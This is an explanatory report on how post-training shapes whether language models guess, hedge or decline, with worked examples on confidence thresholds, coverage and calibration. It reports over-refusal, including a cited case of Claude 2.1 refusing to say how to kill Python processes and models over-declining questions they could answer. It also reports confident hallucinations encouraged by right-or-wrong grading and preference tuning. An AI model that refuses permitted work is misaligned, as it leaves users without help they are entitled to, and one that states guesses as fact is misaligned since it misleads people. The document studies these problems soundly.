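# How post-training changes whether language models guess, hedge or decline, and whether they decline hard questions they could answer

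## Guessing, hedging and declining, and the training that shapes them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, answers in a style people like and refuses harmful requests. Post-training also affects how the model handles questions it may get wrong. Developers want fewer false statements, and a model that declines to answer more often will make fewer, but it may also withhold correct answers.

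In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Each of those replies is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as true. The reply "3 July" gives no sign that it might be wrong, so the person asking may send a card on the wrong day or copy the date into a biography. If the model had said it was unsure but thought the birthday fell in autumn, it would have hedged, which means giving an answer and marking it as uncertain. That answer is right but vague, and the asker would need a few minutes to check it. If the model had said "I don't know", it would have declined, and the asker would have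 to look elsewhere. Declining does no further harm if the model had no date to give, but if it would have produced the right date when pressed, the asker has lost a correct answer and cannot tell. If the question were about a drug dose, a wrong answer could injure someone, and so could a missing one if no pharmacist is at hand.

### What each kind of training tells the model

In pretraining, a model learns to give high probability to the text it sees. None of this text is labelled true or false, a central point in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the article that accompanied the paper. Models learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. In symbols, err ≥ s − δ, less some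 small corrections, where s is the share of facts that appear once and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the true frequencies. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would fit the text very poorly. Pretraining therefore favours declining about as often as writers do, which is rarely for birthdays, since people who write one down usually know it.

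A pretrained model does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts, attach a good reply to each, and train the model to predict that reply word by word. OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 such examples, and the later open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million. If every reply gives an answer, the model learns to answer questions, including those whose facts it never absorbed, but it learns to decline if some replies are "I don't know". The training rewards only a match with the written reply and does not check whether this particular model had the answer, so whoever writes the examples has to guess that or measure it first.

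In preference tuning, a rater, human or machine, compares two whole replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these choices train a reward model, a second network that gives each reply a score r. It learns to score the chosen reply higher by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Both methods teach the model which replies raters prefer, and a rater who cannot check a fact can judge it only by how the reply looks. Lambert warns that preference data can give too much weight to sounding supportive or confident, at the expense of accuracy and proper uncertainty. Preference tuning would make declining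 rarer if raters mark down "I don't know", but more common if they mark down unsupported claims.

Some preference training uses no rater. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and training steps are all public. For the reasoning version, the team used replies from a 32-billion-parameter model as the chosen ones and replies from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. If the two models decline at different rates, that difference becomes part of the training signal, even if nobody intended it.

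Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a program instead of a judge to score them. The checker for mathematics in Olmo 3 returns 1 when an answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. An attempt that ends in "I don't know" gets the same −0.25 as a wrong answer, while a guess has a chance of being right. When all eight fail, every credit is zero and Ettinger and colleagues drop the group, so the model learns nothing about when to decline from problems it can't solve in any attempt. To get more declining from this stage, a developer has to change the reward.

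Verma (2026) writes in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why* that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and rewards checked by a program teach judgement.

Safety training mostly uses these same signals. Olmo 3 has no separate safety stage, but safety prompts make up about 90,000 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples for the smaller reasoning model and about 12,000 of the 200,000 preference pairs. For harmful requests, the model is trained to imitate or prefer replies that withhold help. It may learn to withhold help based on surface features such as topic or wording, and then withhold it from harmless requests that share them. Lambert recalls a 2023 case in which a user asked Claude 2.1 how to kill all Python processes on a server, and the model apologised and said it should not recommend harming processes. He attributes such cases to system prompts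 and the developers' data guidelines as well as to training.

Developers seldom run these steps once each in a fixed order. DeepSeek-R1 went from reinforcement learning back to supervised fine-tuning and then to reinforcement learning again. Lambert reports that in several newer recipes, developers train a set of specialist models and then merge their skills into one. When a released model declines more than its predecessor, outsiders usually cannot tell which step caused the change. Olmo 3 is an exception because its developers published a version of the model from the end of each stage.

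### Declining and refusing

A model may say "I'm sorry, I can't answer that" for two different reasons. It declines when it lacks the answer or is unsure of it, and it refuses when the request is harmful or against its developer's rules. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched questions to separate the two. One template asks how to find somebody's phone number. If the target is fictional, there is no number and the model should decline. If the target is real and sensitive, the model should refuse, even though a number may well exist. The other two questions are controls with harmless targets, which the model should answer.

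Papers don't use consistent terms for declining from lack of knowledge and declining because of a rule. Son and colleagues call both refusal. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), calls both abstention and then separates three grounds for it: the question cannot be answered, the model's confidence is too low, or the request or reply conflicts with human values. Each ground gets a score between 0 and 1, and a zero on any of them is enough to withhold the answer entirely. The distinction matters in practice because a search tool may supply missing knowledge but will not change a rule.

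Hedged answers are hard to classify when researchers measure abstention. Wen and colleagues class "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain when they should, uses a second model as grader and instructs it to count strong expressions of uncertainty as abstention. A published abstention rate may therefore include replies that gave the person some useful information.

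### Three kinds of question

Some questions have no answer, such as those that ask for an invented person's phone number or rest on a false premise. Declining these questions is correct, but pointing out what is wrong with them is better.

Other questions have an answer, but the model being asked cannot produce it. Kalai's birthday is a definite date, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates when "I don't know" would have been a better reply.

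A question is within a model's reach if the model would usually get it right if it had to answer. Kalai and colleagues give Einstein's birthday as an example of a fact that large models seldom get wrong. Over-declining means declining a question within reach, and this report uses the term only in that sense.

Some models can answer questions that others can't. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spells the word out and reliably gets 1. "I don't know" would therefore be a sound reply from V3 but over-declining from R1. Access to a search engine also changes which questions a model can answer. Some questions fall in between, since a model may answer them correctly on four attempts out of ten. The reply "I don't know" looks the same in all of these cases. To tell them apart, a researcher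 has to ask the question again without letting the model decline, and check the answer.

### Hard for whom?

How often students miss an exam question is a poor guide to whether a language model will miss it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models four sets of exam questions whose difficulty had been measured on real students. They estimated each question's difficulty for the models, β, with a standard formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)) chance of answering correctly. They then compared the difficulty rankings for students and models, where a correlation of 1 would mean that both find the same questions hard. The correlations ranged from 0.13 for medical licensing questions to 0.39 for SAT mathematics.

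The medical set shows the gap most clearly. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current systems probably solve more. There were almost no questions that students found easy and most models failed. Exams cover widely taught material, though, and models do fail some other tasks that people find easy, such as counting letters. Human and model difficulty also agree only loosely on word puzzles. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with 10,000 human solvers per puzzle on the New York Times Spelling Bee, and finds correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and the models' miss rates.

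If training taught a model to decline questions that look hard by human standards, it would withhold many correct medical answers. Li and colleagues also asked the models to rate each question's difficulty. The ratings barely separated the questions a model got wrong from those it got right, averaging 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This evidence is indirect because the models saw the solution when rating each question and did not have to state their confidence in their own answers.

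### The question

OpenAI's article compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model gave far fewer wrong answers, but these percentages don't show how many of the questions it declined it would have answered correctly. Does training against hallucination make models decline difficult questions they could answer? If so, which kinds of training have this effect, and how many correct answers are lost?

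## When declining is the right choice, and how to tell when it is not

Whether a model should answer a question depends on how likely it is to be right and on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ is called the error penalty. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average. Answering therefore beats declining only when

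p > λ/(1 + λ).

The fraction on the right is the confidence threshold. Without a penalty it is 0, so any guess is worth making. It rises to 50% when λ is 1, to 75% when λ is 3 and to 90% when λ is 9.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the rule for pattern-recognition systems, which assign an input to a class or reject it as too uncertain. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) say a system should reject an input when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the fixed loss from rejecting. If a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1, the two versions give the same threshold when the loss from rejecting is 1/(1 + λ).

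The penalty for a wrong answer has to depend on the situation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their argument, that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

A model that follows the rule correctly can still make the wrong choice if its estimate of p is wrong. Suppose λ is 3 and a model puts its chance of being right at 90% when it is really 60%. It answers, expecting to gain 0.6 points per question, and loses 0.6 instead. A model that is right 90% of the time but estimates 60% declines, giving up the 0.6 points per question it would have gained by answering.

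### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so λ is 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is then never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. "I don't know" always scores 0. At least one of the finitely many plausible answers must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer scores more than 0 on average. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, scores about 1/365 of a point on average.

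A review of ten widely used benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" may still score below a false answer.

Kalai and colleagues claim that evaluations contribute to hallucination indirectly, because developers use benchmark scores to choose between data, methods and versions of a model, and so tend to keep the versions that guess. To illustrate this, they had four leading models answer each question twice, compare them, and decline if the answers differed. On SimpleQA, this simple safeguard cut wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject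 it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%.

Developers can resist this incentive, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini had scored slightly higher on accuracy.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Some exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, take off marks for wrong answers and tell candidates in advance. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models. Each question would come with an instruction that the model should answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Testers can get the same effect by leaving wrong answers at 0 and giving 0.75 points for declining.

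Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking of models is arbitrary, because it depends on whether the tester chose a low penalty, which favours bold models, or a high one, which favours cautious models. When the penalty is visible, a single model can adapt to it and do well at every level. They call this behavioural calibration, meaning that the model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and declines otherwise. A tester can check this from right and wrong answers alone, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

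With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer stated in the question, the double-answer safeguard raised the scores of all four models. Gemini 3 Pro went from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question. The models declined more as the stated penalty rose, but without the safeguard, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Small open models barely respond to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them decline more often, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

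To test whether models ignore the threshold because they cannot estimate their own chance of being right, Moon told them the probability that a given answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. They still hardly reacted to the threshold. Moon also cites a test in which GPT-4o, a larger model, declined 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%. So if a model declines more after reading about a penalty, it may be reacting to the wording rather than the number. A tester has to change only the number to find out.

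### Right answers that the best policy gives up

Suppose a test has 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones. A model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30% chance for each hard one. It can tell the easy questions from the hard ones, but not which of the hard ones it will get right. If it answers everything, it will on average get 540 right and 60 wrong on the easy questions, and 120 right and 280 wrong on the hard ones.

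At λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the model should answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. That scores 540 − 60 = 480, while answering everything scores 660 − 340 = 320. By declining, the model avoids 280 errors and gives up 120 right answers. At λ = 4.5 the threshold is about 82%, and answering only the easy questions scores 270, while answering everything scores −870. Without a penalty, answering everything scores higher, 660 to 540.

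Even the best policy at λ = 1 therefore withholds 120 right answers, all of them on hard questions. This doesn't show that the model is too cautious, because it gets each of these questions wrong seven times in ten. Over-declining is any loss beyond that. For example, if the model also declined 100 of the easy questions, it would give up another 90 right answers to avoid only 10 errors, and its score would drop from 480 to 400.

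An accuracy of 30% on the hard questions could arise in two ways. The model may have a 30% chance on each question, as assumed so far, or it may reliably get 120 of them right and the other 280 wrong. In the second case, if it could tell the two groups apart, it should answer the 120, and its score at λ = 1 would rise to 600. If it can't, declining all 400 is still its best choice, but it then declines 120 questions it could have answered correctly. Lowering the threshold would add the 280 errors along with the 120 correct answers, so the remedy is to make the model better at telling which questions it can answer.

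When the penalty for a wrong answer is high, declining can be the right choice even on questions the model could answer. At λ = 4.5, a model with a 75% chance of being right loses about 0.4 points on average by answering. Some over-declining is then justified, and how much depends on the harm an error would do.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show why comparing models requires both. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 10,000 questions, the first gives 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the second gives 7,200 right and 800 wrong. The first has fewer hallucinations and the second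 has higher accuracy over all questions, but neither fact shows which model is better at choosing what to decline. If the second answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, it might also get 99% of them right.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at equal coverage. They count the questions answered by a model trained to decline. They then take a model that answers everything, rank its answers by some measure of confidence, and keep the same number from the top. The model with the lower risk at that coverage has the better trade-off.

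This method also works when nobody can put a number on the harm of an error. A clinic might set the highest risk it will accept and maximize the number of answers, or set the share of questions it needs answered and minimize the risk. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy in both cases has the same form as Chow's rule, which is to rank the questions by their chance of error and answer those below a cut-off. The ranking requires only an estimate of which questions the model is more likely to get wrong, not its exact chance of error on each.

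The 600/400 example shows how much the choice of questions matters. A model that declines the 400 hard questions has a coverage of 60% and a risk of 10%. A model that declines 400 questions at random has the same coverage but a risk of 34%, with 396 right answers and 204 wrong ones. It also declines 264 questions it would have answered correctly, instead of 120.

A model can also lower its risk at a given coverage by getting more answers right, without choosing any better what to decline. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects with an exact formula:

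risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here c is coverage and r₀ is the risk of the original model when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of answers that changed from wrong to right, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the example r₀ is 0.34, c is 0.6 and no answers change, so G_ans is 0. Declining the hard questions gives a G_dis of 0.7 and a risk of 0.10. Declining at random gives a G_dis of 0.34 and a risk of 0.34. If training lowers a model's risk, a developer can use the formula to work out how much of the drop came from better declining.

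Moon counted the right answers that small models lost by declining, comparing methods at equal coverage. For each model, he worked out what would have happened if it had declined the same number of questions but picked those with the lowest P(True), the probability the model gives, in a fresh chat, to its own answer being correct. The models' own choices withheld about 7 more right answers per 100 declined questions than this ranking did. They did no worse than a ranking based on asking the model beforehand whether it knew the answer. But these comparisons are fragile, and the second one changed when Moon replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple text-matching program.

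### Asking again without the option to decline

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, run a forced-answer test in two passes. In the first, the model may answer or decline each question. In the second, it must answer the questions it declined. This sorts the questions into four groups: answered and right, answered and wrong, declined but right when forced, and declined and wrong when forced. The third group contains the right answers the model withheld. *I-CALM* (2026) uses the same method, asking for a best guess after each "I don't know".

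Kalai and colleagues ran a similar test for another purpose. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. When they told it never to decline, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses more than about 0.1, the model does better to decline those questions as a group. But the 5.8 points are more than a quarter of what it got right when told never to decline. The totals don't show whether they came from questions it reliably knows or from lucky guesses.

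Making the model answer each declined question several times would help to separate lucky guesses from questions it can reliably answer. In the 600/400 example, asking once produces 120 right answers among the declined questions, so even the best possible policy seems to have declined questions the model could answer. If the researcher asked each of those questions ten times, the model would get each one right only about three times, which would show that it can't answer them reliably. Luck is an even bigger problem in multiple-choice tests, where blind guessing among four options gets 25% of the declined questions right.

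A forced answer can also differ from the one the model would have given if it had chosen to answer, because the prompt is different. Moon found that some answers changed between prompts and that his results depended on how he treated those cases.

Pan and colleagues summarize the four groups in one number, the Refusal Index, where "refusal" means declining. It is the rank correlation between a question's chance of being declined and its chance of being answered wrongly. It equals 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two chances are unrelated. These chances can't be observed directly from one reply per question, so they assume that the model declines when one hidden, normally distributed quantity passes a cut-off, and answers wrongly when a second such quantity passes its own cut-off. They find the correlation ρ between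 the two quantities that best fits the four counts, and convert it to the index with the formula (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

A good measure of this ability should stay the same when a prompt only makes the model more or less cautious. Pan and colleagues tested this with five models on SimpleQA and report an average change of 0.07 in the index, adjusted for the size of each score. This average understates how much the index moves because increases and decreases cancel out. The average absolute change is about 0.18, a third of the 0.54 for SimpleQA's own summary score. The index measures only how well a model orders questions, so the second pass is still needed to count the right answers lost.

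Published rates of excessive declining can differ because researchers count different questions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an over-abstention rate as the share of all answerable questions that the model declines. By that measure, the best policy in the 600/400 example over-abstains on 40% of questions. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models that answer from supplied documents. It takes the questions a model answers correctly under one reference prompt and counts how often the model declines them under other prompts. This comes much closer to measuring over-declining, although it still includes questions the model got right by luck.

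### What common scores leave out

Any score that covers all the questions has to give a declined question some value, and Zhang and colleagues explain how the usual scores do this. Overall accuracy counts declining the same as a wrong answer. A hallucination rate taken over all questions counts it the same as a right answer, so a model can improve its rate by declining at random. Accuracy minus the hallucination rate puts declining halfway between a right answer and a wrong one. Accuracy on answered questions alone leaves out declined questions, so it doesn't show how many there were.

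SimpleQA sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its summary score is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model gets right and the share of attempted questions it gets right. This equals 2c/(2 − r), where c is now the share of all questions the model gets right and r is the share it declines. An extra answer raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains by answering at any confidence above 20%, a much more lenient threshold than a penalty of 1 sets.

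Hedged replies are hard to classify here too. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the automatic grader mark the same replies ten times for *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions. Hedged replies were among those whose marks varied most. One such reply, about how many years a television character had worked in his department, gave no number but called it a very long time.

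*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model is instructed to answer only if it is confident and is told that declining is better than being wrong. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100, which corresponds to λ = 1. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

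They also report a hallucination rate, which is calculated only over the questions the model did not get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than declining or giving a partly right answer. The table applies these scores to four policies for the 600/400 example.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 1 | Risk | SimpleQA F-score | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate |
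|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 660 | 340 | 0 | 320 | 34% | 66.0% | 100% |
| Decline the 400 hard questions | 540 | 60 | 400 | 480 | 10% | 67.5% | 13% |
| Decline 400 questions at random | 396 | 204 | 400 | 192 | 34% | 49.5% | 34% |
| Decline the 400 hard and 100 easy questions | 450 | 50 | 500 | 400 | 10% | 60.0% | 9% |

The last policy is over-cautious and withholds 90 more right answers than the second policy, yet it has the same risk and a better hallucination rate. The F-score and the score at λ = 1 do reflect this loss. But the F-score is nearly the same for the best policy as for answering everything, even though answering everything produces nearly six times as many wrong answers.

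The hallucination rate also doesn't show whether a model declined questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose two models each give 540 right and 60 wrong answers and decline 400 questions. If forced to answer those 400, one would get them all wrong and the other would get them all right. Both have a hallucination rate of 13% and an Omniscience Index of 48, so only a forced-answer test would distinguish them.

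## How preference tuning changes confidence and declining

In preference tuning, a rater who compares "Nouakchott" with "I'm not sure, but maybe Nouakchott" doesn't know how often the model gets capitals right, so they can't apply a confidence threshold and may pick the wording they like better. If most raters pick the plain answer, the model learns to drop the hedge even when it has good reason to be unsure.

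Even a slight leaning can have a large effect. Suppose raters pick the plain reply in 55% of such pairs. A reward model trained on their choices will score it about 0.2 points above the hedged one, because σ(0.2) is 0.55. Reinforcement learning then raises the reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to where it started. If training runs to its optimum, the odds of a plain reply over a hedged one become

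new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap/β).

With β = 0.1, the odds of an unhedged reply grow about 7.4-fold, so a model that used to hedge half of these replies would hedge 12% of them. If raters had instead favoured the hedged reply 55 to 45, the model would hedge 88%. Training usually stops before this optimum, but the same arithmetic applies to "I don't know", so preference data that favour caution could make a model decline far more often.

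Besides the raters' own taste, bias may come from rating guidelines that favour complete answers or from a reward model that exaggerates a weak pattern in the raters' choices.

DPO aims for the same optimum by raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative to the starting model. It usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. If no reply in those pairs says "I don't know", they provide no direct evidence about when declining is better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies during training, so it may decline and receive a score for that reply.

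### What raters and reward models prefer

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in four sets of preference data used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the raters seem to have disliked hedges without favouring displays of certainty. They may have been right to reject some of the hedged texts, though. When the researchers asked nine models to answer multiple-choice exam questions and state how sure they were, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty.

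One experiment separated wording from correctness by giving the reward model 183 questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of a reply that named no city, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the usual training formula for reward models, the 5.9-point gap between plain openings and hedges corresponds to raters choosing the plain opening 99.7% of the time, a far stronger bias than the raters had shown. The gap may be inflated, because unfinished replies are unlike the training data.

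The language models changed in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 to include their level of certainty. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often than it hedged.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour replies that state high numerical confidence. They took replies from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and made two copies of each. One copy ended with a random confidence score from 7 to 10, the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models favoured the more confident copy, even when raters had rejected the reply. A DPO-trained model showed the same bias when they used it to score replies, so training without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem.

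Leng and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Before preference tuning the ratings were spread out, and afterwards they clustered near the top. It is less clear whether calibration got worse. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers. They write that standard reinforcement learning raised this error, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, the error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. For Mistral 7B answering directly, it rose slightly on five of six datasets.

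Their results on grade-school mathematics suggest that calibration error can fall because a model gets more answers right, even while it stays overconfident. When Llama 3 reasoned step by step, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. In both cases the error is almost exactly the share of wrong answers, as it would be for a model that claims near-total confidence every time. With a rule such as "decline below 7 out of 10", the model would still have declined almost no questions.

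Leng and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the reward. In the first, they trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. In the second, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score for each reply:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5).

Here r̂ is the reward for the reply without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of rewards, and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If a reply scores one point below average, stating 90% confidence lowers its reward by 0.8 points, and stating 10% raises it by 0.8.

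On common-sense questions, the adjusted reward cut Llama 3's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.05 with no loss of accuracy. But the model had mostly learned to state lower confidence, and was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, stayed at 0.58, where 0.5 is random guessing. A version of the first correction for DPO raised Mistral 7B's AUROC on mathematics from 0.53 to 0.72, although on an object-counting task it stayed near 0.5. Preference data can therefore teach some useful caution if they link confidence to the quality of the reply, but the training signal here was still the raters' choice between replies, not a check that an answer was correct.

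### Calibration before and after tuning

The best-known early evidence is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare the probability GPT-4 gave its chosen answers to multiple-choice exam questions with how often those answers were right. The calibration error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. The graphs don't show which stage of post-training caused the increase. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still relies on that report for its general claim that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

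*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) follows one Mistral 7B model through training and finds the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions better calibrated than the DPO version. It attributes the difference to the training loss. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model minimises its loss by matching the frequencies in its data, so if 70% of the texts give answer A, it does best by giving A a probability of 70%. Preference losses don't reward this match. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives a similar explanation. It reports that supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88, while DPO and reinforcement learning made the model's confidence less reliable.

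In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of pretrained and tuned models 22,267 short factual questions. They measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to each piece of its answer. The tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence as their pretrained versions. The exact ratios are unreliable because counts for the same pretrained model differ between parts of the paper, from 23 to 63 in one case.

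They also tested every stage of Tülu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1. The number of confident errors rose from 63 in the pretrained model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Confident right answers also rose, from about 6% of all questions to 25%. If a developer had kept only answers with at least 95% confidence, the pretrained model would have answered 7% of questions, and 4% of those answers would have been wrong. The final model would have answered 28%, with 13% of those answers wrong. To get back to the lower error rate, a developer would have to raise the cut-off or recalibrate the model.

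Huang and colleagues blame the DPO loss, because it always falls a little further when the gap between the chosen and rejected replies widens. The loss does behave this way, but its push to widen the gap weakens quickly. If x is the gap multiplied by β, the push is proportional to σ(−x), which is 0.5 when x is 0 and 0.007 when x is 5. Their proof also doesn't show that a wider gap between two training replies makes the model surer of unrelated facts. They tested a version of DPO that caps the gap. After one pass through the data, models trained with it made only 2.4% fewer confident errors than models trained with standard DPO. After eight passes they made 35% fewer, because errors had kept rising under standard DPO.

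Some of the overconfidence comes from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave the tuned models a bare question and answer line without chat markers, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral 7B and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B. They conclude that changed weights explain most of the increase in confident errors over the pretrained models, but removing the chat format eliminated 85% of that increase for Llama 3.

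Direct counter-evidence comes from *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares pretrained and post-trained Qwen3 models and finds that post-training lowered calibration error and raised AUROC at every model size and with all three ways of measuring confidence. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.40. Its accuracy on their questions also fell from 46% to 38%, which by itself makes a confident model look worse calibrated. The effect of post-training on calibration therefore seems to depend on the questions and the measure as well as the training.

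Developers can reverse much of the loss of calibration caused by preference tuning. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model's confidence to correct the tuned model's confidence. On medical exam questions, this cut the calibration error of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO from 25% to 5%. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model further, and *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends the weights of the pretrained and tuned models.

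Simply asking a tuned model to be careful may remove a larger share of its right answers than of its errors. Huang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. This removed only 5.6% of its confident errors, and the model kept just 65% of its confident right answers.

### Declining at each stage of training

Calibration experiments usually require an answer, so they don't show how often a model would decline. *AbstentionBench* measures that on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, depend on opinion or rest on a false premise. Others ask about facts that may have changed since training, or are unclear about what the person wants. Post-trained models had the most difficulty with questions that lacked necessary context. For example, someone might give a drug's dose per kilogram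 and ask how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting information needed to solve mathematics and science questions.

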